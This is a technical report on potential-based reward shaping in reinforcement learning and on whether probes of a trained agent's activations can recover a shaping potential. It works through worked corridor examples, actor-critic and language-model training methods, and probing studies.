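# Detecting shaping potentials in a trained agent's internal value representations

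## What is a shaping potential, and how does it change the values an agent learns?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In its best-understood form, the designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, Φ, as a hint of how promising the state is. The agent gets a little extra reward when it moves to a more promising state and a penalty when it moves to a less promising one. Done properly, this leaves the best behaviour unchanged but changes the agent's predictions, because the value it learns for each state differs from the unshaped value by that state's potential.

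### States, values and a short corridor

Murphy (2025) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state is the agent's situation, described fully enough that earlier events add nothing to predicting what happens next. An action is a move available to the agent in a state, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The base reward, R, is the reward for the task itself. The discount factor, γ, is usually a little below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. The reward for the agent's next move counts in full, and a reward t moves after that is multiplied by γᵗ.

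The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onward if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average action in s.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, s1, s2, s3 and the goal. It starts in s1 and can step forward or back, and the episode ends when it enters the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. If the agent always steps forward, its next move from s3 earns the full reward, so V(s3) = 1. From s2 the reward comes one move later, so V(s2) = 0.9, and from s1 it comes two moves later, so V(s1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

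If the agent in s2 steps back once before carrying on as usual, it receives no reward for the step and lands in a state worth 0.81, so the action value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The value of s2 is 0.9, so the advantage of stepping back is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

### The bicycle that went in circles

An agent that wanders at random will soon reach the end of this corridor. In a large maze, or when controlling a robot arm that has to open a microwave, it may never reach a reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. One remedy is to reward progress toward the goal as well. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) traces this idea to the psychologist Skinner, who taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement toward it.

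A reward for progress can earn an agent more than reaching the goal does. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and then to reach a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Circling did earn more under the rewards they had written, so the behaviour was not a failure of learning.

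The same problem can occur in the corridor. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.3 for each step from s1 to s2 or from s2 to s3, with no penalty for stepping back. An agent in s2 that goes straight to the goal now collects 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If it moves back and forth between s2 and s3 forever, it collects 0.3 on every second step, for a total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

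Modern learning algorithms are as prone to this problem as older ones. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents in small grid mazes a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. In 20 runs, none of the agents learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal.

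### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any potential Φ, and for a move from state s to state s' add the shaping term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent then trains on the shaped reward R' = R + F. Ng and colleagues proved that R' and R have the same optimal policies. This holds even if the potential is poorly chosen, though a misleading one may slow the agent's learning.

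They also proved a converse. For any bonus outside this form, there is some environment in which it makes the agent learn the wrong behavior, so a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works has no such guarantee with any other kind of bonus. In a particular environment, though, an arbitrary bonus may do little harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared two tasks. On a 20 × 20 grid, a plain bonus for moving right or down led agents into reward loops, and the agents got worse as training went on. A similarly crude bonus for balancing a pole on a cart did not perform nearly as badly.

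### Why the values shift by exactly Φ

The theorem follows from a cancellation. Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the states the agent visits in order. The discounted total of all the shaping terms along the way is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(x₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(x₁). The same happens to Φ(x₂), and to every state after it except the last. After N steps all that remains is

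γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀).

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Under conditions that come below, the first of the two leftover terms vanishes, and the shaping terms add up to −Φ(x₀) whatever route the agent took. Every possible future from a state s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), and so does their average:

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The same argument works when the agent's first action is fixed in advance, which gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential depends on the state and not on the action, so all the actions available in s lose the same amount and their ranking cannot change. In the advantage the shift drops out altogether:

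A'(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a).

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive these identities for any policy, not just the optimal one. The identities therefore apply to trained and partly trained agents, whose policies are rarely optimal, provided that V and V' are both values of the policy the agent actually follows.

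In the corridor example, let the potentials be 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for s1, s2 and s3, and 0 for the goal. The agent now receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 for the step from s1 to s2, and 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 for the step from s2 to s3. For the last step, it receives the task's reward of 1 minus s3's potential, so 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. We can calculate the shaped values from these rewards alone. V'(s3) is 0.4, V'(s2) is 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6, and V'(s1) is 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81.

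| State | Base value V | Potential Φ | Shaped reward for stepping forward | Shaped value V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| s3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In each row the last column is the base value minus the potential. The base values rise towards the goal and the shaped values fall, but both correspond to the same behaviour. We can check this for the step back from s2. Its shaped reward is −0.3, because the agent gives up a potential of 0.3 and arrives in s1, which has none. The shaped value of s1 is 0.81, so the shaped action value is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.429. Subtracting the shaped value of s2 gives 0.429 − 0.6 = −0.171, as before.

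The agent also no longer gains by shuttling between s2 and s3. The step from s2 to s3 adds 0.24, the step back subtracts 0.33, and each round trip loses 0.057 after discounting. Over an endless series of round trips, the discounted shaping terms sum to −0.3. An agent that walks straight from s2 to the goal also receives −0.3 in shaping, but it gets the reward at the end as well.

### When the cancellation fails

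Everything above depends on the leftover term γᴺΦ(x_N) approaching zero as N grows. In a task that never ends, it does so if Φ is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero. An unbounded potential might grow fast enough to keep the term from approaching zero.

The shaping term must also use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. Suppose a designer leaves it out and uses the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, while the agent still discounts at 0.9. Moving from s2 to s3 then gives a reward of 0.3, and moving back one step later gives −0.3, which is discounted to −0.27. The agent therefore gains 0.03 from each round trip, so it is rewarded for looping, as in the bicycle example.

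Tasks that end need more care, since N is then finite and γᴺΦ(x_N) may be large. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a choice between two exits. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state of zero potential, with γ at 0.9, the shaped return is 900 for the first exit and 109 for the second. The agent therefore learns to take the exit with no reward, as it would for any γ above 10/99. Removing the shaping term from the final step does not solve this, because different potentials in the states just before the exits can cause the same distortion. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. This is why the goal in the corridor has a potential of 0, even though it is the most promising state there.

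This rule has an awkward side effect, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured in a maze with lava. Their potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode, so the lava also had to have a potential of 0. Halfway along the route, under a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. As the theorem guarantees, dying never became the best policy, because the shaping terms add up to the same total however an episode ends. But the theorem doesn't cover behaviour during training, and early on, agents that had not yet learned this died in the lava more than twice as often.

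Practice also departs from the exact identity in smaller ways. Many training runs cut episodes off at a time limit. Grześ would set the potential to zero there too, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential and accepted a leftover of at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential, with γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. Their software also rescaled rewards during training, so V' = V − Φ held only approximately. Departures like these will probably blur the potential in a real network, even before any error in the network's own learning.

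### A potential that leaves nothing to predict

Some potentials help far more than others. In the lava maze, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference. The ideal potential is Φ = V, which makes V' = V − Φ zero in every state.

In the corridor this means potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Stepping forward from s1 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Stepping forward from s2 gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the last step gives 1 − 1 = 0. Stepping back from s2 gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which is its advantage. The shaped reward immediately reflects how good each action is, so the agent has no delayed consequences to estimate. Many agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts value. With this shaped reward, if the agent always steps forward,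 a critic that outputs zero everywhere is perfect.

The shaped value is zero only under that policy. An untrained agent that dawdles in the corridor has a base value below 0.81 at the start, so its shaped value is negative and rises to zero as the agent improves.

In practice Φ is a guess at V, because a designer who already knew V would have little need to train an agent. For a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A good guess gives the agent a head start. Murphy cites Wiewiora's proof that shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the agent's values at Φ instead of at zero, if the agent stores them in a table.

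Recently, other AI systems have begun to supply the guess. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave pairs of camera pictures of a simulated robot arm to a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and asked it which picture was closer to a goal described in words. They trained a second network on the answers and used its output as the potential, squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9 and set to zero at terminal states. The answers were often poor, with accuracy ranging from 48 to 75 per cent across seven tasks, compared with 49.5 per cent for always choosing the same side. Shaping still sped up learning on the tasks where the labels were better than chance. In a separate test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko made every label wrong on purpose, and the agent still learned to pursue the true reward.

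In that system, Φ is the output of a network and changes as new labels come in. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed. Later work extended it to potentials that change over time, where the shift in a state's value depends on the potential when the agent visits that state. A search for Φ inside such an agent would be a search for a function that is still changing, or at least one that changed during training.

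### Two questions

An agent trained with a potential raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether Φ can be found inside the agent. The critic in the corridor has to output 0.6 for s2. It could represent 0.9 and 0.3 separately and subtract, or it could learn 0.6 directly, since training never shows it the two parts. Experiments can provide evidence about which of these a particular network does.

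The other question is what the agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means. Finding out what the agent stores might not answer this. The base reward and the shaped reward make the same behaviour optimal in every state, and they belong to a class of rewards that differ only by shaping, none of which is privileged. An agent that stored 0.3 for s2 might be using the number as a hint about where the goal lies, or it might value high potential in itself, and it would walk down the corridor the same way in either case.

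## Which parts of a trained agent would carry a trace of the potential?

The natural place to look for a trace of the potential Φ is in the agent's value estimates, since shaping changes every value by Φ. Some agents choose actions by comparing stored values, but others use values only during training, and some language models never learn any. So the first step is to find out how the agent learns.

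### A table of action values

Q-learning is the simplest case. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, its current estimate of Q(s, a). After each step it works out an error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it received and the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. It then changes the entry by a fixed fraction of δ, called the learning rate.

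In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. The first receives the shaping term and starts from a table Q₀. The second receives only the base reward but starts from Q₀ + Φ, which adds each state's potential to all of that state's entries. Wiewiora proved that if the two have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

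The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have matched so far, and write D(s, a) for the total change to an entry. The first learner's next error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The second learner has no shaping term in its reward, but it has Φ in its table, so its error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'), and the two errors are equal. The changes to both tables start at zero, so they stay equal at every later step. In the corridor, with Q₀ at zero, the first step from s2 to s3 gives the first learner an error of 0.24, which is its shaping reward. The second learner's error is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3, which is also 0.24. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first learner's entry goes from 0 to 0.12 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.42.

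The two learners also choose each action with the same probability throughout training if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between a state's entries, because their tables differ by the same Φ(s) in every entry for s. Most rules are of this kind, including always taking the highest-valued action, doing so with occasional random actions, and softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. Yet with enough experience the first table converges to Q* − Φ and the second to Q*, the base action values of the best policy.

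| Table entry | Learner with shaping rewards | Learner started at Q₀ + Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Q₀ | Q₀ + Φ |
| Fully learned | Q* − Φ | Q* |

In the shaped learner, the trace therefore builds up with experience and is absent from states the agent never visited, whereas in the other learner it fades with experience and survives only where the agent has learned little. Anyone looking for Φ in a trained table would need to know which states the agent had visited, and finding it would not by itself show that the agent had ever received a shaping reward.

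Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, as in the deep Q-network (DQN). The exact equivalence is then less useful in practice, because a designer cannot easily set a network's initial outputs state by state, and an update for one state changes the outputs for others. But a DQN still picks actions by comparing its value estimates, so removing those estimates would also remove the policy. If the DQN learned accurately from shaped rewards, its outputs contain −Φ.

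### Actor and critic

In an actor-critic agent the two jobs come apart. A critic that has learned well outputs V − Φ. The actor learns from estimates of the advantage, and agents usually build these from one-step errors like the one above, with the critic's output in place of the table. If the critic is shifted by exactly Φ, the error under shaping is

δ' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s) = δ.

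V need not be accurate here. If an unshaped critic misestimates a state's value, and the shaped critic's estimate is that same wrong value minus Φ, the two critics still have the same error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this match is exact only under the same conditions as V' = V − Φ itself.

The generalized advantage estimator of Schulman and colleagues is a weighted sum of the errors along the agent's path, δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate uses observed rewards before relying on the critic. Because shaping leaves each error unchanged, the sum is also unchanged, and the actor receives the same training signal.

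Schulman and colleagues also interpret the estimator as a kind of shaping. If Φ is the critic's estimate V, the shaped reward for a step is r + γV(s') − V(s), which is δ. The estimator is the sum of these shaped rewards, discounted by γλ instead of γ. Such an agent in effect uses its critic as a potential, whether or not a designer adds another one.

At the start of training, though, the critic has not yet learned to subtract Φ. Suppose its outputs are the same as they would be without shaping. Each error then differs by the shaping term F, and if x₀ is the current state and x₁, x₂ and so on are the later ones, the advantage estimate changes by

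−Φ(x₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(x₁) + γλΦ(x₂) + (γλ)²Φ(x₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every action. The rest favours actions that lead to states of high potential, and it vanishes only when λ is 1. The actor therefore learns to seek high potential for a while. This effect fades as the critic learns to account for the shaping, but by then it has changed which states the agent visits and what it learns there. This is probably a large part of how shaping speeds up learning in such agents, and it also lets Φ influence an actor whose final training signal does not contain Φ.

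Policy-gradient methods can work without a critic. The simplest version multiplies the total reward that followed an action by the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the total. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that this has no effect on the average update. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so the directions, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. Φ(s) depends only on the state, so it multiplies that whole sum and contributes nothing to the average.

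Shaping can make individual updates more or less noisy, depending on the potential. In a one-step example, Gupta and colleagues show that a positive potential makes them noisier if it is more than twice the reward of any action. They suggest that this may often happen when a designer uses the optimal value as the potential and the agent's first policy is poor. So the optimal value can be a bad potential for an agent without a critic, even though it leaves a perfect critic nothing to predict.

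If the critic can't see what Φ depends on, it will at best contain a blurred version of Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents saw a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells from their own position, while the potential depended on where they were in the whole maze. Two places can look the same but have different potentials, and the critic must give the same output for both. If it minimises squared error, the best output is the average of V − Φ over all the places that look the same, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

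### Layers that both parts share

In many agents, the actor and critic share a set of layers, called a trunk, that processes the observation, and each has its own small output head. Training the critic changes the trunk, so features that help to predict V − Φ can form in layers that the actor also uses, even though the advantages contain no Φ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's training signal dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

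In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, with the actor and critic either sharing layers or using separate ones. They estimated the mutual information between an agent's features and various quantities, which measures how much the features reveal about each quantity. With PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the actor and critic specialised when their layers were separate. Compared with the shared network's features, the critic's contained 324 per cent more information for telling consecutive moments of play from unrelated ones, and the actor's contained 96 per cent less.

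Information about value rose by 41 per cent in the critic and by 37 per cent in the actor. The actor's increase is odd, because nothing had trained the separate actor to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic, through the advantages, had led the policy towards observations that contained more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before, but more was available.

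Garcin and colleagues did not study designed potentials, so applying their result to Φ is an extrapolation. Their result does suggest that an actor could still carry information about the potential when the actor and critic are separate networks. In practice, no critic is shifted by exactly Φ, and a shaped critic's errors might steer the actor towards different observations. Finding information about Φ in the actor would not show that the actor had learned it from the critic, since the observations themselves may reveal Φ.

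Some algorithms deliberately train the actor's network to predict value. Phasic policy gradient, which Garcin and colleagues also tested, does this periodically through an extra output, because it can improve the actor's features. If the rewards are shaped, the targets are estimates of V − Φ, so the actor learns from the potential directly, even if its network is otherwise separate from the critic's.

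### A learned model of the reward

Other agents learn to predict the reward for each step and use the predictions to plan. If such an agent trains on shaped rewards, its reward model learns only the sum R' = R + F, so the trace combines the potentials of the states before and after each step. The trace is also steadier than in a critic, because R' stays the same throughout training if the potential is fixed, while a critic's target includes the base value V, which changes whenever the policy improves.

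In tasks with rare rewards, R is zero on most steps, and on those steps an accurate model predicts the shaping term alone. That can be enough to recover the potential. Suppose the agent can move from s to s' and back again, and the base reward is zero both ways. Call the predicted rewards f for the move there and g for the move back. Then

f = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and g = γΦ(s) − Φ(s').

Adding γ times the second equation to the first removes Φ(s') and gives

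Φ(s) = −(f + γg) / (1 − γ²).

In the corridor, moving from s2 to s3 earns 0.24 and moving back earns −0.33. The formula gives −(0.24 − 0.297) / 0.19 = 0.3, the potential of s2. This works only because we already know that the base reward is zero on both steps. We couldn't tell from the model's predictions of 0.24 and −0.33 alone that these rewards come from shaping.

### Language models trained without a critic

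GRPO, a common method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, uses no critic. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is used as the advantage for every token, or piece of text, in that answer.

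Suppose a designer adds shaping to this, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero once an answer is complete. The question is the starting state s₀, and each added piece of text leads to a new state. Over an answer with N steps the shaping terms telescope to

Φ(x_N) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀).

All the answers start from the same question, so every score falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The average falls by that amount too, and the spread does not change. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and each score is 0.5 from it. With Φ(s₀) = 0.3, the scores become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7, the average becomes 0.2, and each score is still 0.5 from the average.

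This is stronger than the result for policy gradients, where shaping cancels on average. Here it cancels in every group, so the model makes the same updates it would have made without shaping, apart from rounding. The potential therefore leaves no trace in the weights and can't speed up learning.

The cancellation still needs a matching discount and a final potential of zero, which *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires for language-model agents that take several turns. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses potentials but doesn't meet the second condition. It sets the potential to zero at the question and uses a learned score for reasoning quality as the potential of the response. The shaping terms for a response therefore add up to its final score. These scores differ between responses, and the model learns from the differences because subtracting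 the group average doesn't remove them.

The effect of shaping also depends on whether the algorithm scores whole answers or single steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that rewards each reasoning step, normalises the step rewards across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from there on. Shaping no longer cancels in this calculation. Take two answers, one with two steps and one with four, and again let Φ(s₀) be 0.3. The shaping rewards total −0.3 in each answer, so the average over all six steps is −0.1. Subtracting that average from every step leaves the short answer with −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 and the long one with −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, before division by the standard deviation. The shaping now favours longer answers, even though the potential may have nothing to do with length.

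Dividing by the standard deviation can do much more damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and it received a small reward when its prediction was better than the previous one. These rewards resemble shaping terms, and they could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. But early in training every attempt in a group often failed, so apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, only the prediction rewards differed between attempts. Dividing by their standard deviation enlarged them to full size, whatever their original scale. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed.

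In total, eleven runs with this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. Those on ALFWorld ended with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success rose back to its level in training without the extra reward. Wang's potential depended on the model's own predictions, so the 1999 theorem did not cover it. With a proper potential and scores for whole answers, the extra reward would have created no differences between answers for the normalisation to enlarge.

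Some recent methods apply a potential to the advantage rather than the reward. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a language model attempt the same task several times and defines the potential of a situation as the average return of the attempts that passed through it. It then normalises the change in potential at each step and adds it to the advantage. An attempt that opens the right cabinet but fails later can still earn credit for opening it. Zheng and colleagues note that this is not a reward transformation with the usual guarantee. The potential directly affects which actions the policy learns to prefer, but no network has to store it, because the algorithm computes it from each batch of attempts.

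### What the exact theory leaves out

The results so far mostly concern optimal policies, average updates and critics that have learned their task. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and two agents with the same optimal policy can still learn different policies.

One reason is the agent's initial values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines the first update to an entry in a value table whose entries all start at Q_init. The entry rises only if R' is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. The same shaping reward can therefore encourage an action in one agent and discourage it in another with a higher Q_init.

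One test of this used a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal value as the potential, so that the best actions earned a shaped reward of 0 and all others earned less. When the entries started at 1, each action the agent tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it had to keep trying them all. When they started at −1, the first mediocre action it tried looked better than the untried ones, so it kept repeating that action. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps. An agent whose entries started at 0 converged quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle.

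Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which raises the reward for each ordinary step by b. They tested it with a DQN on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, gave the best policies. The shift determined whether the agents learned the task reliably, even though it doesn't change how the potential ranks non-terminal states.

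Shaping does not always help. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that some agents with the smaller field of view got stuck in loops in a maze without lava and never learned the task, even with the potential based on the shortest path. Because that potential was negative, it gave a small bonus for standing still, which they suspected was causing the problem. They shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty, but this did not remove the problem.

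*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing a trace of shaping in an actor. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run, and rewarded upright posture, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-placed joints, either directly or through a potential. Potentials made learning only slightly faster, but results varied less between runs and performance was much less sensitive to the weights of the shaping rewards. Robots trained on the base reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping corrected. Average height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards and 0.639 metres with potentials, so the potential held the policy less tightly to its target.

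If the theory held exactly, a potential would not change which gait is best, and the straighter legs would have to come from the path that learning took. But Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they used Φ(s') − Φ(s) while the agent discounted at 0.99. That difference is equal to

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s'),

which is an exact shaping term plus a direct reward of 0.01 × Φ(s') at every step. The direct part is small, but a running robot collects it a hundred times a second. The experiment can't tell us which of the two straightened the legs.

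### When the potential is the agent's own value estimate

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, replace the designer's guess at a potential with the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a constant η. The potential therefore changes as the agent learns. They prove that the process converges in the tabular case if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

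The end point follows from the identity in the first section. Write V₀ for the base value of the best policy and U for the value the agent finally learns. Once learning has settled, the potential is ηU and no longer changes, so U = V₀ − ηU. This gives

U = V₀ / (1 + η) and Φ = ηV₀ / (1 + η).

Adamczyk and colleagues reach the same result in their proof, but their printed theorem omits the η in the numerator of the potential. The η must belong there, because U and Φ have to add up to V₀. For γ = 0.9, the guarantee covers η up to about 0.053. With η = 0.05, the learned value of s2 in the corridor would be 0.9 / 1.05, or about 0.857, and its potential would be about 0.043.

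In this case, the learned value, the base value and the potential are all multiples of one another. A method that can read any one of them from the network can read the other two by rescaling, so finding Φ wouldn't show whether the network stores it separately. The action values settle at Q₀ − ηV₀/(1 + η), where Q₀ now denotes the base action values, so the gaps between actions keep their full size while the state values shrink. Scaling down the rewards would have shrunk both.

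Adamczyk and colleagues also show that no fixed potential produces the same sequence of updates as the method, even though the end point looks like ordinary shaping. On 40 Atari games, with the best non-zero η chosen for each, the method improved a DQN's score by more than 10 per cent in 21 and lowered it in six. The best single setting was η ≈ 2, far outside the range the proof covers. If networks trained at that setting reached the same end point, which nobody has shown, their values would be about a third of the base values.

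### Once the critic is gone

An actor-critic agent needs its critic only for training, so a developer can release the agent without the critic, which is the only part trained to output V − Φ. If the actor and critic shared a trunk, the released agent still contains the layers that the critic helped to train, along with any actor features that an extra value output helped to form. If the networks were separate, only the actor remains, and its training signal contained Φ only to the extent that the critic had failed to learn it. Any trace would then lie in habits left over from training, such as a preferred route or a gait, but a different potential or a different random start might have produced the same habits.

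After training, a DQN keeps its value estimates and a planning agent keeps its reward model, because neither can act without them. A language model trained on group averages has no critic. If its developers applied potential-based shaping correctly to whole-answer scores, its weights are the same as they would be without shaping, so no inspection of them could find the potential.

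## What have probes found so far about value and reward inside trained networks?

Researchers have found information about future reward inside game-playing agents and language models, sometimes using only a weighted sum of a network's activations. But no published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a known potential and then looked for that potential inside the network. The existing studies show how well the methods work on value itself and some of the ways they can give misleading results.

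### How researchers train and score a probe

An activation is the number that one unit of a network produces for a given input, so a layer of 128 units turns each observation into a list of 128 numbers. A probe predicts some other quantity from that list. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which describes a way to monitor robots while they work, sets out the usual steps. Researchers feed recorded observations into the network, save each layer's activations, and label them with the true value of the quantity they are looking for. They then fit a function from activations to labels. A linear probe computes

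prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the network itself unchanged.

Researchers train a probe to predict labels they choose. For s2 in the corridor, the label could be the base value of 0.9, the shaped value of 0.6 or the potential of 0.3, and probes for all three might succeed on the same activations. A report that a network "represents value" therefore means little until we know which reward defined the labels.

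A probe is scored fairly on data that wasn't used to fit it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) splits the data by episode, so steps from the same episode are never used for both fitting and scoring. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe that always gives the most common answer may often be right. If the most common answer is correct 60 per cent of the time and the probe is correct 84 per cent of the time, the probe has gained 24 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 0.6 of the possible improvement.

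A flexible probe can also learn to compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. One check is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, the probe's success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that even a good probe only tests what information is present. The network may not use that information. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that language-model agents often chose the worse action in states where a probe ranked the actions correctly.

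### Value in a Pong agent

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used PPO to train agents to play Pong, a two-player game, and looked for value in networks with a separate actor and critic. They trained one set of probes using the critic's outputs as labels and another without labels. Probes that need no labels would be useful for an agent whose values nobody knows.

The search without labels relied on the symmetry of the game. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if a moment is worth f(s) to one player, the same moment seen from the other side, s', should be worth −f(s). The probe therefore minimised

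[f(s) + f(s')]²,

which is zero when the two values cancel. A probe that output 0 everywhere would also achieve this, so Dumas and colleagues added a second term,

[1 − |f(s)|]² + [1 − |f(s')|]²,

which pushes the outputs towards 1 and −1.

In the late layers of the critic, this search found weighted sums of activations that behaved like value. In the policy network, it mostly found sums that tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, and only the probes trained with labels identified value.

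Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned a true value function. The search method could also explain the result. The ball's side switches sign when the players swap places and can be coded as 1 or −1 at every moment, so it satisfies both terms perfectly. Value satisfies the second term less well because it is close to zero whenever the game is even. The search would probably have selected the ball's position even if the policy network had also represented value.

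A potential would cause the same kind of confusion. Suppose the designer gives each player a potential Φ of 0.3 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −0.3 when it is on the player's own side. The base value V, the potential Φ and the difference V − Φ then all switch sign between the players. All three satisfy the symmetry condition, so meeting it would not show which one the search had found. Using the critic's outputs as labels would not help either, because a shaped agent's critic estimates V − Φ.

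Dumas and colleagues' work was exploratory, and they computed no numerical score for their probes. Their agent was also poorly suited to the test because its value estimates stayed mostly flat until the ball had passed the paddle, which left little variation for a probe to detect.

### Rewarding states and maze goals
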